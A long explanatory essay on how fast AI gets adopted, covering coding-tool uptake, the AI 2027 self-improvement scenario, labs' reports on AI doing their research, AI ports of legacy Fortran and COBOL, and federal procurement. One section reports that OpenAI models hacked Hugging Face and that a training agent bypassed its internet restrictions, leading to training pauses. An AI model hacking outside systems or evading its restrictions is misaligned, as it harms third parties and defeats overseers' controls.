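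Orosz (2026), in *Deepdive*, looked at how ten technology companies choose AI coding tools. A travel company with 800 engineers worried about becoming dependent on one vendor, and a software company with 700 called security its biggest challenge. Executives at another company were uncomfortable about going from $40 a month for Copilot to $65 for Cursor, while Claude's team plan cost about $150. If an engineer costs $10,000 a month, the extra $110 for Claude pays for itself once it makes the engineer 1.1% more productive. Executives who refuse must either doubt that the tool is able to do this or have a budget they can't change, which is friction. Even a direct account of a firm's reasons may not separate doubts about ability from friction.

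Changes over time suggest that ability mattered as well. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from roughly 3% in spring 2025 to 12% in September and 18% in January 2026. This was partly because more people had heard of it, but the share using it among those who had also rose, from about 10% to 24% and then 32%. The programmer Simon Willison's explanation, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, is that two new models were only slightly better than the ones before, but that was enough for code that had needed very close attention to almost always do what he had asked. That improvement made coding agents far more attractive without requiring any change to procurement rules.

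Growth seems to have continued. Uvik Software, a consultancy in Anthropic's partner network, reports that a later JetBrains survey put Claude Code at 39%. The surveys may not be strictly comparable, and a doubling within months could come from better models or from large firms finishing their reviews. Separate trends for small and large firms would help to show which. If both jumped soon after a model release, the models' ability had probably been limiting adoption, but if large firms followed months later, approval was probably holding them back.

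Approval doesn't guarantee regular use either. LeadDev's *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (2026) put adoption of Claude Code at 78% in September but daily use at only 50%. One engineering leader in the piece called the gap a procurement problem in disguise, because engineers were going around the approved tools to find something better. If so, some engineers who seem reluctant to use AI just don't want to use the tool their company bought.

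"Fast but not instant" seems about right for software. Jellyfish (2026), a company that sells tools for managing engineering teams, found that Copilot fell from first place to third in a year, behind Claude Code, which had not been an option in its previous survey. Organisations that change their main tool that quickly are not taking decades to adopt new ones. But developers can often install a tool themselves, test its work within minutes and find much of what they need to know in the code. The pension agency has undocumented cases, and a mistake there might not show up until someone's pension fails to arrive.

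## The case that takeoff happens inside the laboratories first

The company that builds an AI model can adopt it more easily than any outside customer. Its researchers don't have to run a tender, get a certificate or connect the model to a forty-year-old database before they start using it. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff were estimating how much Claude Mythos Preview helped them, a month before the company published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks. Security checks are quick. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it went ahead, usually within seconds, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026).

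If those agents are improving AI itself, each model can help the next one arrive sooner, and this depends little on whether customers adopt them. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of the leading American laboratories will grow from a few thousand workers to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI, within a year or two. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is the best-known account of what could follow.

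Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. A shortage of computing power can slow AI progress, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories can slow the automation of the economy. Someone who takes both seriously will expect a gradual takeoff over decades. *AI 2027* rejects the first kind, because smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. A reader can therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about hospitals and law firms and still expect a very fast capability takeoff.

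### How the loop runs in *AI 2027*

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research and uses each one to help build the next. A multiplier measures how much AI speeds up this research. At 1.5, the company improves its algorithms as much in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best internal AI | Multiplier | Best model it has released |
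|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast coder that needs careful management | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the best research engineers | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | An improved Agent-3 that does most of the research | 10 | Agent-1 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

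"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 model in March 2027. Together they match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms still improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because somebody has to choose the right experiments and wait for the results.

The loop then moves from coding to research. With coding automated, OpenBrain can quickly produce training exercises for the things Agent-3 does badly, such as coordinating thousands of copies or judging which experiments are worth running. Agent-3 improves at both and then helps build Agent-4. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If research judgement is much harder to train than coding, the multiplier might stay near 4 for a long time.

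OpenBrain needs customers mainly at the start. It earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute, so it depends on sales and investors to fund the data centres it will need for the loop. The Defense Department's procurement process delays its adoption of OpenBrain's models but doesn't slow the research. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 to itself, and releases the cheaper Agent-3-mini in July 2027 only because its rivals are catching up with its older models. By then its research is going at least ten times as fast as it would without AI. If the government had taken five years to buy Agent-1, the story would be much the same, unless the lost sales had left OpenBrain unable to fund its data centres.

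### What the laboratories report about themselves

Laboratories have published some relevant figures, but nearly all are self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

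Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guessed in a post that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. People also have to review what the AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the new constraint at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict.

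Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers research as well as code, using an R&D Automation Index that rates work from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026) explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the models were assessing their own contribution.

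Even an accurate index wouldn't show how much faster research is going. Suppose its shares are shares of working time, AI makes the 26% ten times as fast, and 10% of the work gets no faster. If AI makes the remaining 64% 1.2 times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 1.5 times as fast. If it makes that 64% twice as fast, research becomes about 2.2 times as fast.

Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines once AI has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. This is a sensible thing to watch, but Anthropic is either halfway to that threshold or well past it, depending on whether work done under close human direction counts.

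The evidence is thinner on research judgement, the ability that *AI 2027*'s forecast depends on most. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice could be improved on, which favoured the models. In another test, Claude agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

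OpenAI claimed in September to have an automated "research intern", but the claim has similar limits, since people still set the priorities and often have to step in. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July it reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently finds the models useful, but the figure measures an input to research rather than its results.

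How much AI models can speed up code depends heavily on how well optimised it already is. Given unoptimised code for training a small model, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In a harder test by METR, described by The Decoder, six AI models were given training code for a small language model that people had already improved through dozens of rounds. The models could spend up to $10,000 but made only small further gains. Much of the work at a leading laboratory is presumably closer to METR's test, because competent people have already found the easy improvements.

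Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is evidence against the view that the loop is already running fast, but it doesn't contradict *AI 2027*, in which the multiplier reaches 2 only around the end of 2026. Outsiders also can't easily check the finding. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that its conclusion wasn't adequately supported, because the staff survey was weak evidence and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the broader criticism that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

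### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more staff or chips from outside. Their condition, in simplified form, is:

return to research effort × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

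If a laboratory makes its algorithms 1% more efficient, its models become more capable, which adds to its research effort and makes the algorithms more efficient again. Each round of improvement adds more than the last if that second gain is bigger than 1%, but the acceleration fades if it is smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1 for the return to research effort and 6.5 for the response of capability to better algorithms. Takeoff therefore requires research effort to respond to capability by more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

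To estimate the actual rate, they took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave roughly no gain, from Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. A rate of 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold gain. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

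This conclusion could easily change. If the true gain was only twofold, the figure drops to about 4% per point. But the calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which it grows tenfold. Tenfold growth would lower the threshold to about 7%, in which case the loop was already strong enough. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the total gain was only 1.2-fold after the first 8 points and fourfold after all 16, each of the later points added about 16%.

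Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR (2026), said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Waiting for obvious signs may not help. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements could begin to compound before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be fast for other reasons. In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect physical limits to stop such growth eventually, but don't know when.

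A self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI might still do little for a pension agency. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become superb at tasks that can be checked automatically, such as making training code run faster, while a lack of data holds it back on messier work. Progress in the laboratories would then accelerate with little effect on economic output, even before procurement and certification delayed adoption.

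### What the loop still needs from outside

*AI 2027* assumes that about half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute. Automated researchers speed up only the algorithmic half. The table shows the overall pace under that assumption, where 1 is the pace without AI's help.

| Multiplier on algorithms | Overall pace if compute keeps growing | Overall pace if compute stops growing |
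|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 25 |

A halt in compute growth would more than cancel AI's contribution at a multiplier of 1.5, but would hardly be noticeable at a multiplier of 10. Limits on compute could therefore delay the start of a takeoff by years but do little to slow one already under way.

The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding another 100,000 AI researchers mostly lengthens the wait for chips. *AI 2027* allows for some of this. In its scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at 50 times human speed, but research goes only 50 times faster.

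Revenue from customers pays for some of the laboratories' chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if more compute remains important, even minor friction in selling models will slow revenue and further growth. But investors fund much of the laboratories' spending, based on what they expect AI to earn later. A two-year procurement delay at a pension agency therefore affects a laboratory only if it and thousands of similar delays lower those expectations or make the company more cautious. Amodei's reluctance to reserve enough data centres for his most optimistic forecast suggests that uncertainty about adoption is already having some effect.

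Even well-funded laboratories can't always get chips and electricity quickly. Export controls keep many advanced chips from Chinese laboratories, and Anthropic says chip production and the expansion of power grids could hold AI back, although it thinks a stall is unlikely. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A cancelled project doesn't necessarily reduce the industry's compute, because the developer may be able to build somewhere else.

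The August 2026 pause on grid approvals for data centres in Texas is a limit of the same kind. It delays sites that are waiting for a connection but doesn't shut down those already running, so it would matter more for models that companies plan to train in later years than for their current research. Other states could also take some of the projects.

Safety failures have affected the loop more directly. OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it was preparing for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September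 2026) says its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These delays were short, but the amount of research lost in a pause grows with the multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a two-week pause loses research that would take three weeks without AI, while at 50 it loses nearly two years' worth. A laboratory with a rival close behind would find a pause much harder to accept at the higher multiplier.

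OpenAI announced a broader pause by 25 September. An agent in a training run had got around its internet restrictions five days earlier, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). This time OpenAI also stopped its most capable models from using tools, which it defined broadly. AI systems that do research can't run experiments without tools, so the pause applied to the automated workforce as well as to the models in training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

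## Old software: can AI rewrite the systems that block it?

A legacy system can delay AI even in an organisation that is eager to use it. Suppose the pension agency wants an AI agent to answer questions about payments. A modern program would let the agent look up one person's record in a second. The agency's 1970s program may only read a file of changes every night and print the results, so the agent would have nothing to query during the day. The program is hard to change because its rules are undocumented and too few staff can read its code. If it also depends on a machine that the manufacturer no longer supports, the agency can't easily move it to another one.

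The agency doesn't always have to replace the program. Engineers can build a wrapper, a small new program that passes requests to the old one and translates the replies. An AI agent that can use a computer could also type into the old screens, as a clerk does. Both methods would let the agency start using AI sooner, but somebody would still have to find the right lines of fifty-year-old code when a new law changes the pension rules.

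### How slowly agencies replace old systems

The US Government Accountability Office's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) gives a baseline for how long replacement takes without much help from AI. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies for the three systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the resulting 69 on attributes such as age, security risk and operating cost, and identified the worst 11.

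Those 11 systems are between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight use outdated programming languages, four have unsupported hardware or software, and seven have known security vulnerabilities. Both of the Treasury's systems use COBOL, a business language from 1959, and assembly language, in which programmers write instructions for one type of processor. Fewer and fewer people have the skills to maintain code in either language.

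GAO made a similar list of ten systems in June 2019. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of them. They planned to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and they had no date for the last. Four systems on the 2019 list are also among the 11. The lists show how long an agency can keep using a system that everyone agrees it should replace, but not how long a typical replacement takes, because GAO was looking for the worst cases.

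Much of this delay has little to do with writing code. Only three of the 11 systems had a plan that included milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what would happen to the old system. The Defense and Energy departments had no plan for theirs. AI could help describe the work, but officials would still have to find the money and commit to dates. Agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their IT budgets, on operating and maintaining existing technology in fiscal 2025, although nobody knows how much of that goes to legacy systems.

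Replacing old software can go wrong even when the new software already exists, as it did at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records, and abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and delays. For the fourth, which began in 2017, it chose a commercial product and installed it at five medical centres. It paused in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians said the system wasn't meeting their expectations. Installations started again in 2024, but in March 2025 GAO reported that users at the first five centres were still generally dissatisfied. Writing code faster would have helped with some of their complaints, but the department's main problem was fitting a product to the way its hospitals work.

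### Why a nuclear laboratory worried about Fortran

Scientists face a problem similar to the COBOL one. Many of the programs that simulate weather, oceans and nuclear weapons are written in Fortran, a language from the 1950s. Fortran still runs very fast on ordinary processors (CPUs), but it is harder to use on graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI work and a growing share of scientific computing.

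In *An evaluation of risks associated with relying on Fortran*, Shipman and Randles (2023) estimated the risks to Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, over the following 15 years. They wrote before AI agents could port large programs, so their estimates assume that people would have to do the rewriting.

| Risk within 15 years | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| The laboratory can't staff Fortran projects with top computer scientists and engineers | Very likely |
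| Fortran prevents effective use of important advances in computing | Very likely |
| Fortran programs perform poorly on GPUs | Likely (55–80%) |
| The laboratory can't staff Fortran projects with top computational scientists and physicists | Even chance (45–55%) |
| Maintenance becomes expensive in staff or money | Even chance |
| Fortran inhibits new features or physics | Even chance |
| Fortran programs perform poorly on future CPUs | Very unlikely (5–20%) |

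(The percentages follow a scale that US intelligence agencies use. Shipman and Randles give "very likely" as 80–85%, which is probably a misprint for 80–95%, since their next grade starts at 95%.)

Job advertisements support the worry about staff. A search of one American site found 1,299 that mentioned Fortran, compared with 47,919 for C++ and 128,745 for Python. On the hardware side, the laboratory began trying in April 2019 to make one of its main programs work with Nvidia's Fortran compiler, which turns the code into instructions for the chip. Four years later, it still couldn't build the program.

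Some of the reviewers disagreed. One thought expensive maintenance was virtually certain, because industry pays for most C++ tools but the laboratories would have to pay for Fortran's. Another objected that the laboratory was treating its future as outside its control. This reviewer argued that it could buy computers that suit Fortran, and that spending $10 million on a better compiler would be far cheaper than replacing all of its Fortran code.

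That second argument depends on the cost of replacement, which AI is reducing. But AI also makes it easier to stay with Fortran. Shipman and Randles note that an experienced programmer can learn the language without much trouble, but learning the structure of the laboratory's largest programs can take months or years. An AI model that can explain those programs to a new employee weakens one of the reasons for replacing them. It doesn't help when a compiler doesn't work, so hardware may become a more common reason than a shortage of people for rewriting old code.

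Los Alamos soon began trying AI translation itself. The laboratory had tens of millions of lines of Fortran, and a 20-person team started with sets of 1,000 to 1,200 lines, according to *Translate Fortran to C++ with AI and RAG* (Dickman, 2025). The team hoped to have a method to share with colleagues within a few years.

### From 256 lines of code to 140,000

Three later projects tested AI by having it translate Fortran into C++ code that uses Kokkos, a framework that lets one program run on CPUs and on GPUs from different manufacturers. *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues, 2025) covers six kernels, short routines that each do one heavy calculation. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) describes the port of FESOM2, which simulates the world's oceans and sea ice. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific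 Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) describes the port of NICAM, a Japanese model of the global atmosphere.

| | Six kernels | FESOM2 | NICAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortran code | 129–256 lines each | About 74,000 lines | About 140,000 lines |
| AI model | GPT-5, o4-mini-high and two open-weight models | Claude Opus 4.7 | Mainly Claude Fable 5 |
| Human supervision | None during a run | Ocean modellers set the strategy and reviewed plans and changes | Researchers gave 797 instructions and approved each milestone |
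| Time | Hours per kernel | 17 days on which the team saved changes | 23 active days |
| Main test | Results close to the Fortran's | Five simulated years against the Fortran | 100 ten-day simulations with each version |
| Speed | The two closed models' code beat the Fortran | A GPU node ran 1.6–3.7 times as fast as a CPU node on detailed grids | 1.71 times as fast as the Fortran on the same GPU |

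The speed figures aren't directly comparable, because NICAM's Fortran could already use GPUs, while the FESOM2 figure compares the new code on two kinds of hardware. Neither of the two larger projects reported how many hours people spent on it, so the times don't account for human labor.

Gupta and colleagues removed people from the process altogether. One AI agent translated a Fortran kernel, and others compiled the result, ran it and compared its output with the original's. If a step failed, another agent tried to repair the code, up to ten times. Once the code gave the right answers, the system spent five rounds trying to make it faster. Each kernel cost no more than a few dollars with the OpenAI models.

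The paper first appeared in September 2025, and a later revision covers 120 runs. GPT-5 produced a correct translation in 29 of its 30 runs and completed all the rounds of optimisation in 24. The two open-weight models, which anyone can download, each produced a correct translation in 19 of 30. The hardest kernel came from a real climate model and was split between two files. GPT-5 translated it correctly all five times, while one open-weight model succeeded once and the other twice.

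Even with a success rate of 29 in 30, a port of a large program would probably contain mistakes. If it needed 100 such translations, each with the same independent chance of being right, the chance that all 100 would be right is only about 3%. Somebody would have to find the mistakes, and the automatic tests couldn't always do that. For one kernel that uses random numbers, the test checked only that the answer wasn't zero. A few versions of another kernel passed even though they had skipped part of the calculation, which made them appear to run faster than the chip physically could.

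When Koldunov and colleagues first tried to port FESOM2 using AI, the AI kept making small "improvements", such as replacing a lookup table with an approximate formula. The results looked plausible but took a long time to debug. On the second attempt, they told Claude to translate line by line and improve nothing. They could then treat any difference in behaviour as a mistake in the port, without having to judge whether the new physics was better.

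They also divided the work into two stages. Claude first translated the Fortran into about 20,000 lines of plain C, keeping only the options the chosen simulation used, and then turned the C into about 31,000 lines of C++ that could run on GPUs. The first GPU version gave good results but was 3.8 times slower than a CPU node, because it spent most of its time copying data between the CPU and GPU. Claude then removed most of the copying and reorganised the main calculations, which made the GPU version faster than the CPU one.

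The worst mistake was in a constant that keeps the simulation stable. It should have been 0.1, but the port used 0.000000001. The program passed its short tests, but the simulation became unstable in the central Arctic after about 110 simulated days. Claude had taken the wrong value from a comment in the code. After that, Claude had to quote the exact file and line whenever it made a claim about the Fortran.

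NICAM was almost twice as large, and Ren and colleagues skipped the intermediate C version. For each routine, they saved the inputs and outputs of the Fortran, fed the same inputs to the new code and required almost identical outputs. All the physics routines passed, but the combined model still miscalculated the heat radiation reaching the ground. The port was missing the step that calculates the surface temperature at startup. The tests of individual routines couldn't detect the omission because they supplied the correct temperature.

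The AI usage would have cost about $5,589 at list prices, which is trivial for a national climate model. The main constraints were the researchers' subscription limits and the time they needed to check the work, because Claude wrote code faster than they could inspect it. They gave more than half of their 797 instructions after the main porting stage, during review and final testing. They later thought they had been more cautious than necessary, so a second port might need fewer instructions.

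A fourth project suggests that these results don't depend on one AI product. In *ORB5X*, Sadr, Lanti and colleagues (2026) used several coding agents to port a Fortran program that simulates the plasma in fusion reactors. A developer reviewed each change and kept it only if it brought the results closer to the original's, or made a necessary next step possible without worsening the match. The electric and magnetic fields in the two versions matched to almost the computer's full precision.

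None of these projects has completely replaced the old program. The FESOM2 port covers about 74,000 of the full package's roughly 269,000 lines, and it still can't save a simulation and restart it later. The NICAM port rejects options outside the chosen configuration. But the Los Alamos team was working with about a thousand lines at a time in early 2025, and within 18 months small groups were porting programs about a hundred times as long. The evidence that AI can't cope with large legacy programs is therefore out of date.

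### Why a correct port gives different numbers

Even a perfect translation of a climate model won't produce exactly the same weather. Computers usually store a number to about 16 significant digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total.

A computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, even if the program has no mistakes. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

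A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors, so it adds the numbers in a different order from a CPU. It may also multiply and add in a single step, which rounds once instead of twice. A new language and compiler can change the order too. These changes can alter the sixteenth digit of a result, which nobody would notice in most programs. But the atmosphere is chaotic, so simulations of it magnify tiny differences. After enough simulated days, two correct versions of the same model will show storms in different places.

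This makes real mistakes hard to recognise, since a port with a subtle error in its physics will also drift from the original. Koldunov and colleagues got around part of the problem by compiling their C version the same way as the C++ and running both on a CPU with the additions in the same order. Without a mistake in either version, the results should then agree exactly, and they did for a full simulated year of 17,280 steps.

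The comparison with the original Fortran had to be statistical. Over five simulated years, the average sea surface temperatures typically differed by 0.006°C, and the deep ocean showed no drift. Sea ice movement matched less well, with a correlation of about 0.92. One pair of simulations can't show whether that gap is ordinary variation or a small error.

Ren and colleagues dealt with this by running each version of NICAM 100 times. They changed the starting temperatures by no more than a ten-billionth of a degree, let chaos do the rest, and scored 59 quantities from each run of the port:

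z = (value in the port's run - average of the Fortran runs) / standard deviation of the Fortran runs

A score of 2 means the port's result lies two standard deviations from the Fortran average. Of the port's 5,900 scores, 95.3% were between -2 and 2. When the researchers scored each Fortran run against the other 99, the share was also 95.3%. By this measure, replacing the Fortran program with the port affected the results no more than a negligible change in the starting temperature did.

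But the simulations lasted only ten days, and the mistake in FESOM2 took 110 simulated days to show. NICAM's stricter tests of individual routines would probably catch a wrong constant, but Ren and colleagues accept that these tests don't systematically cover unusual conditions. Scientists who want to use a port for decades of simulated climate have to run it for much longer and check the results carefully. A better coding model doesn't remove that work, although a faster program shortens it.

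### What good tests make possible

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, went much faster, covering 535,496 lines in 11 days in July 2026, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. The NICAM project averaged about 6,100 lines of Fortran per active day and FESOM2 about 4,400. Lines of code are a crude measure, but a gap of eight times or more is too large to dismiss.

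Tests probably explain much of it. A test for Bun can be a short JavaScript program with one right answer, and it works the same way whatever language Bun is written in. An AI agent can therefore change the code, run the tests and correct its mistakes without waiting for a person. No such test can show an agent that the Arctic will become unstable in 110 days.

But the tests weren't Sumner's only advantage in producing half a million lines of code. He created Bun, so he knew what it was supposed to do. The developers who use it can also go back to an earlier version if something breaks, while a pensioner whose payment doesn't arrive has no such option. To find out how much the tests contributed, somebody would have to repeat the port with most of them hidden from the AI and count the extra mistakes.

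Few legacy systems come with good tests, but their owners can often make some. The pension agency has decades of payment records, so it could run ten years of old cases through the new program and compare every payment. Its task is in one respect easier than a climate scientist's. COBOL programs usually calculate money in exact decimals with fixed rounding rules, so the old and new programs should agree to the penny.

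Rare cases would still cause trouble. The old program may have a rule for someone who divorced twice, worked abroad and then returned to government service, but ten years of records may contain no such person. An exact copy would also repeat old errors. Suppose the comparison reveals that the agency has been underpaying some widows since 1987. AI might correct the code in a minute, but officials would have to decide whether the widows are owed money, and for how many years.

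### COBOL in "quarters instead of years"

Anthropic's blog post *COBOL modernization with AI* (23 February 2026) says that AI can let teams modernise COBOL systems "in quarters instead of years". Anthropic argues that understanding old code has always cost more than rewriting it. The people who wrote the programs have retired, and the documentation hasn't kept up with decades of changes. Programs may also depend on each other in ways that are hard to see, such as when one reads a file that another writes. Claude Code can read all the code, map these connections and describe what each part does.

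Investors took the post seriously. IBM makes the mainframes that run many important COBOL programs, and its shares fell by more than 13% that day, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *IBM gets a taste of the Anthropic treatment*. It was their biggest one-day fall since October 2000. But a share price only reflects what investors expect, and Oreskovic describes investors panicking at every report of a new AI capability.

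IBM had long sold its own services and tools for modernising COBOL, some of which already used AI. If customers could buy that help and still kept their old systems, the cost of understanding code may not have been the only obstacle. Many use mainframes for work that must be reliable, such as cash machine transactions. Even if every line of the translation is correct, a bank has to show that the new program can handle the same load without failing. Anthropic could reply that the earlier tools weren't good enough to change the economics, and the Fortran ports make that plausible.

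The post doesn't name any organisation that has finished such a migration, so its estimate of "quarters" is a seller's forecast. Anthropic also leaves much of the work to the customer's engineers, who choose the order of the work and the design of the new system, and decide whether the tests are sufficient. Old and new code then run side by side while the team replaces one component at a time. A convincing example would be a bank or agency that had switched off its old system and recorded how long the whole project took, including the months before anyone wrote code.

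### What remains after AI has written the code

An invented example shows how Anthropic's claim could be true even if AI does nothing to speed up approval. Suppose a migration would take 48 months without AI, of which 55% goes on understanding and writing code, 35% on testing and 10% on approval. AI makes the first part 20 times as fast and testing twice as fast. As with the bottleneck formula, each part's time is divided by its own speed-up:

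26.4/20 + 16.8/2 + 4.8/1 = about 14.5 months

That is just under five quarters instead of four years. Changing the assumptions shows which of them matter.

| Assumption | Code | Testing | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 26.4 months | 16.8 | 4.8 | 48 |
| Code 20 times as fast, testing twice as fast | 1.3 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 14.5 |
| Instant code, testing twice as fast | 0 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 13.2 |
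| Code 20 times as fast, testing four times as fast | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 10.3 |
| Code 20 times as fast, testing no faster | 1.3 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 22.9 |

Once AI writes code 20 times as fast, a perfect coding model would save only another 1.3 months. Making testing four times as fast instead of twice as fast would save 4.2 months. The last row is plausible if people have to read everything the AI writes, as the NICAM researchers found. To finish sooner, then, an agency should probably spend money on collecting old cases and automating comparisons rather than wait for a better model.

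The example leaves out the time before the project starts, which the GAO audit suggests is long. If the agency spends five years agreeing on a plan and finding the money, the whole process takes nine years without AI and a little over six with it. AI then makes the project 3.3 times as fast but the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast.

Cheaper rewriting might also shorten those five years. Officials put off replacing old systems partly because the projects are expensive and often fail. If the AI cost as little as it did for NICAM, an agency could port one component and compare its results with the old program's before committing to the whole migration. Contract and authorisation rules would still limit how soon it could start, and a successful trial wouldn't guarantee funding for the rest.

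## Civilian government procurement

Suppose the pension agency leaves its old program alone for now and tries to buy something simpler, an AI service that helps staff draft letters and look up the pension rules. An employee could subscribe to a similar service at home in five minutes, but the agency has to find the money, invite offers, choose a supplier and make sure the service won't leak pensioners' records.

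### From a stated need to daily use

A federal agency first needs funding for a new project. Agencies send budget requests each September to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that also sets rules for buying technology. The requests cover the fiscal year that starts in October of the following year, so even if Congress passes the budget on time, the agency waits about a year for the money unless it can pay from its existing technology budget.

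Staff then research the market, define what they need, publish a solicitation (a formal invitation to bid), compare the offers and award a contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a contract under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award. The officials blamed market research requirements and an approval process that can take up to a year. They said that at that pace, agencies are no longer buying innovation.

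A commercial AI service normally runs in the supplier's cloud, so it also has to go through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. FedRAMP reviews the security of a cloud service once, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the full review. At the start of fiscal year 2025, in October 2024, final authorisation was taking over a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025). FedRAMP had authorised little more than 350 services in 13 years.

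After FedRAMP approves a service, an agency still needs its own authorisation to operate, which OMB tells agencies to obtain before they deploy an AI system. An official at the pension agency has to decide whether the service is safe enough for pension records. AI adoption consultant Jesse Lambert writes in FedScoop's *The White House wants quicker AI adoption. Can agencies make it happen?* that tools can spend months in evaluation while their makers keep changing them.

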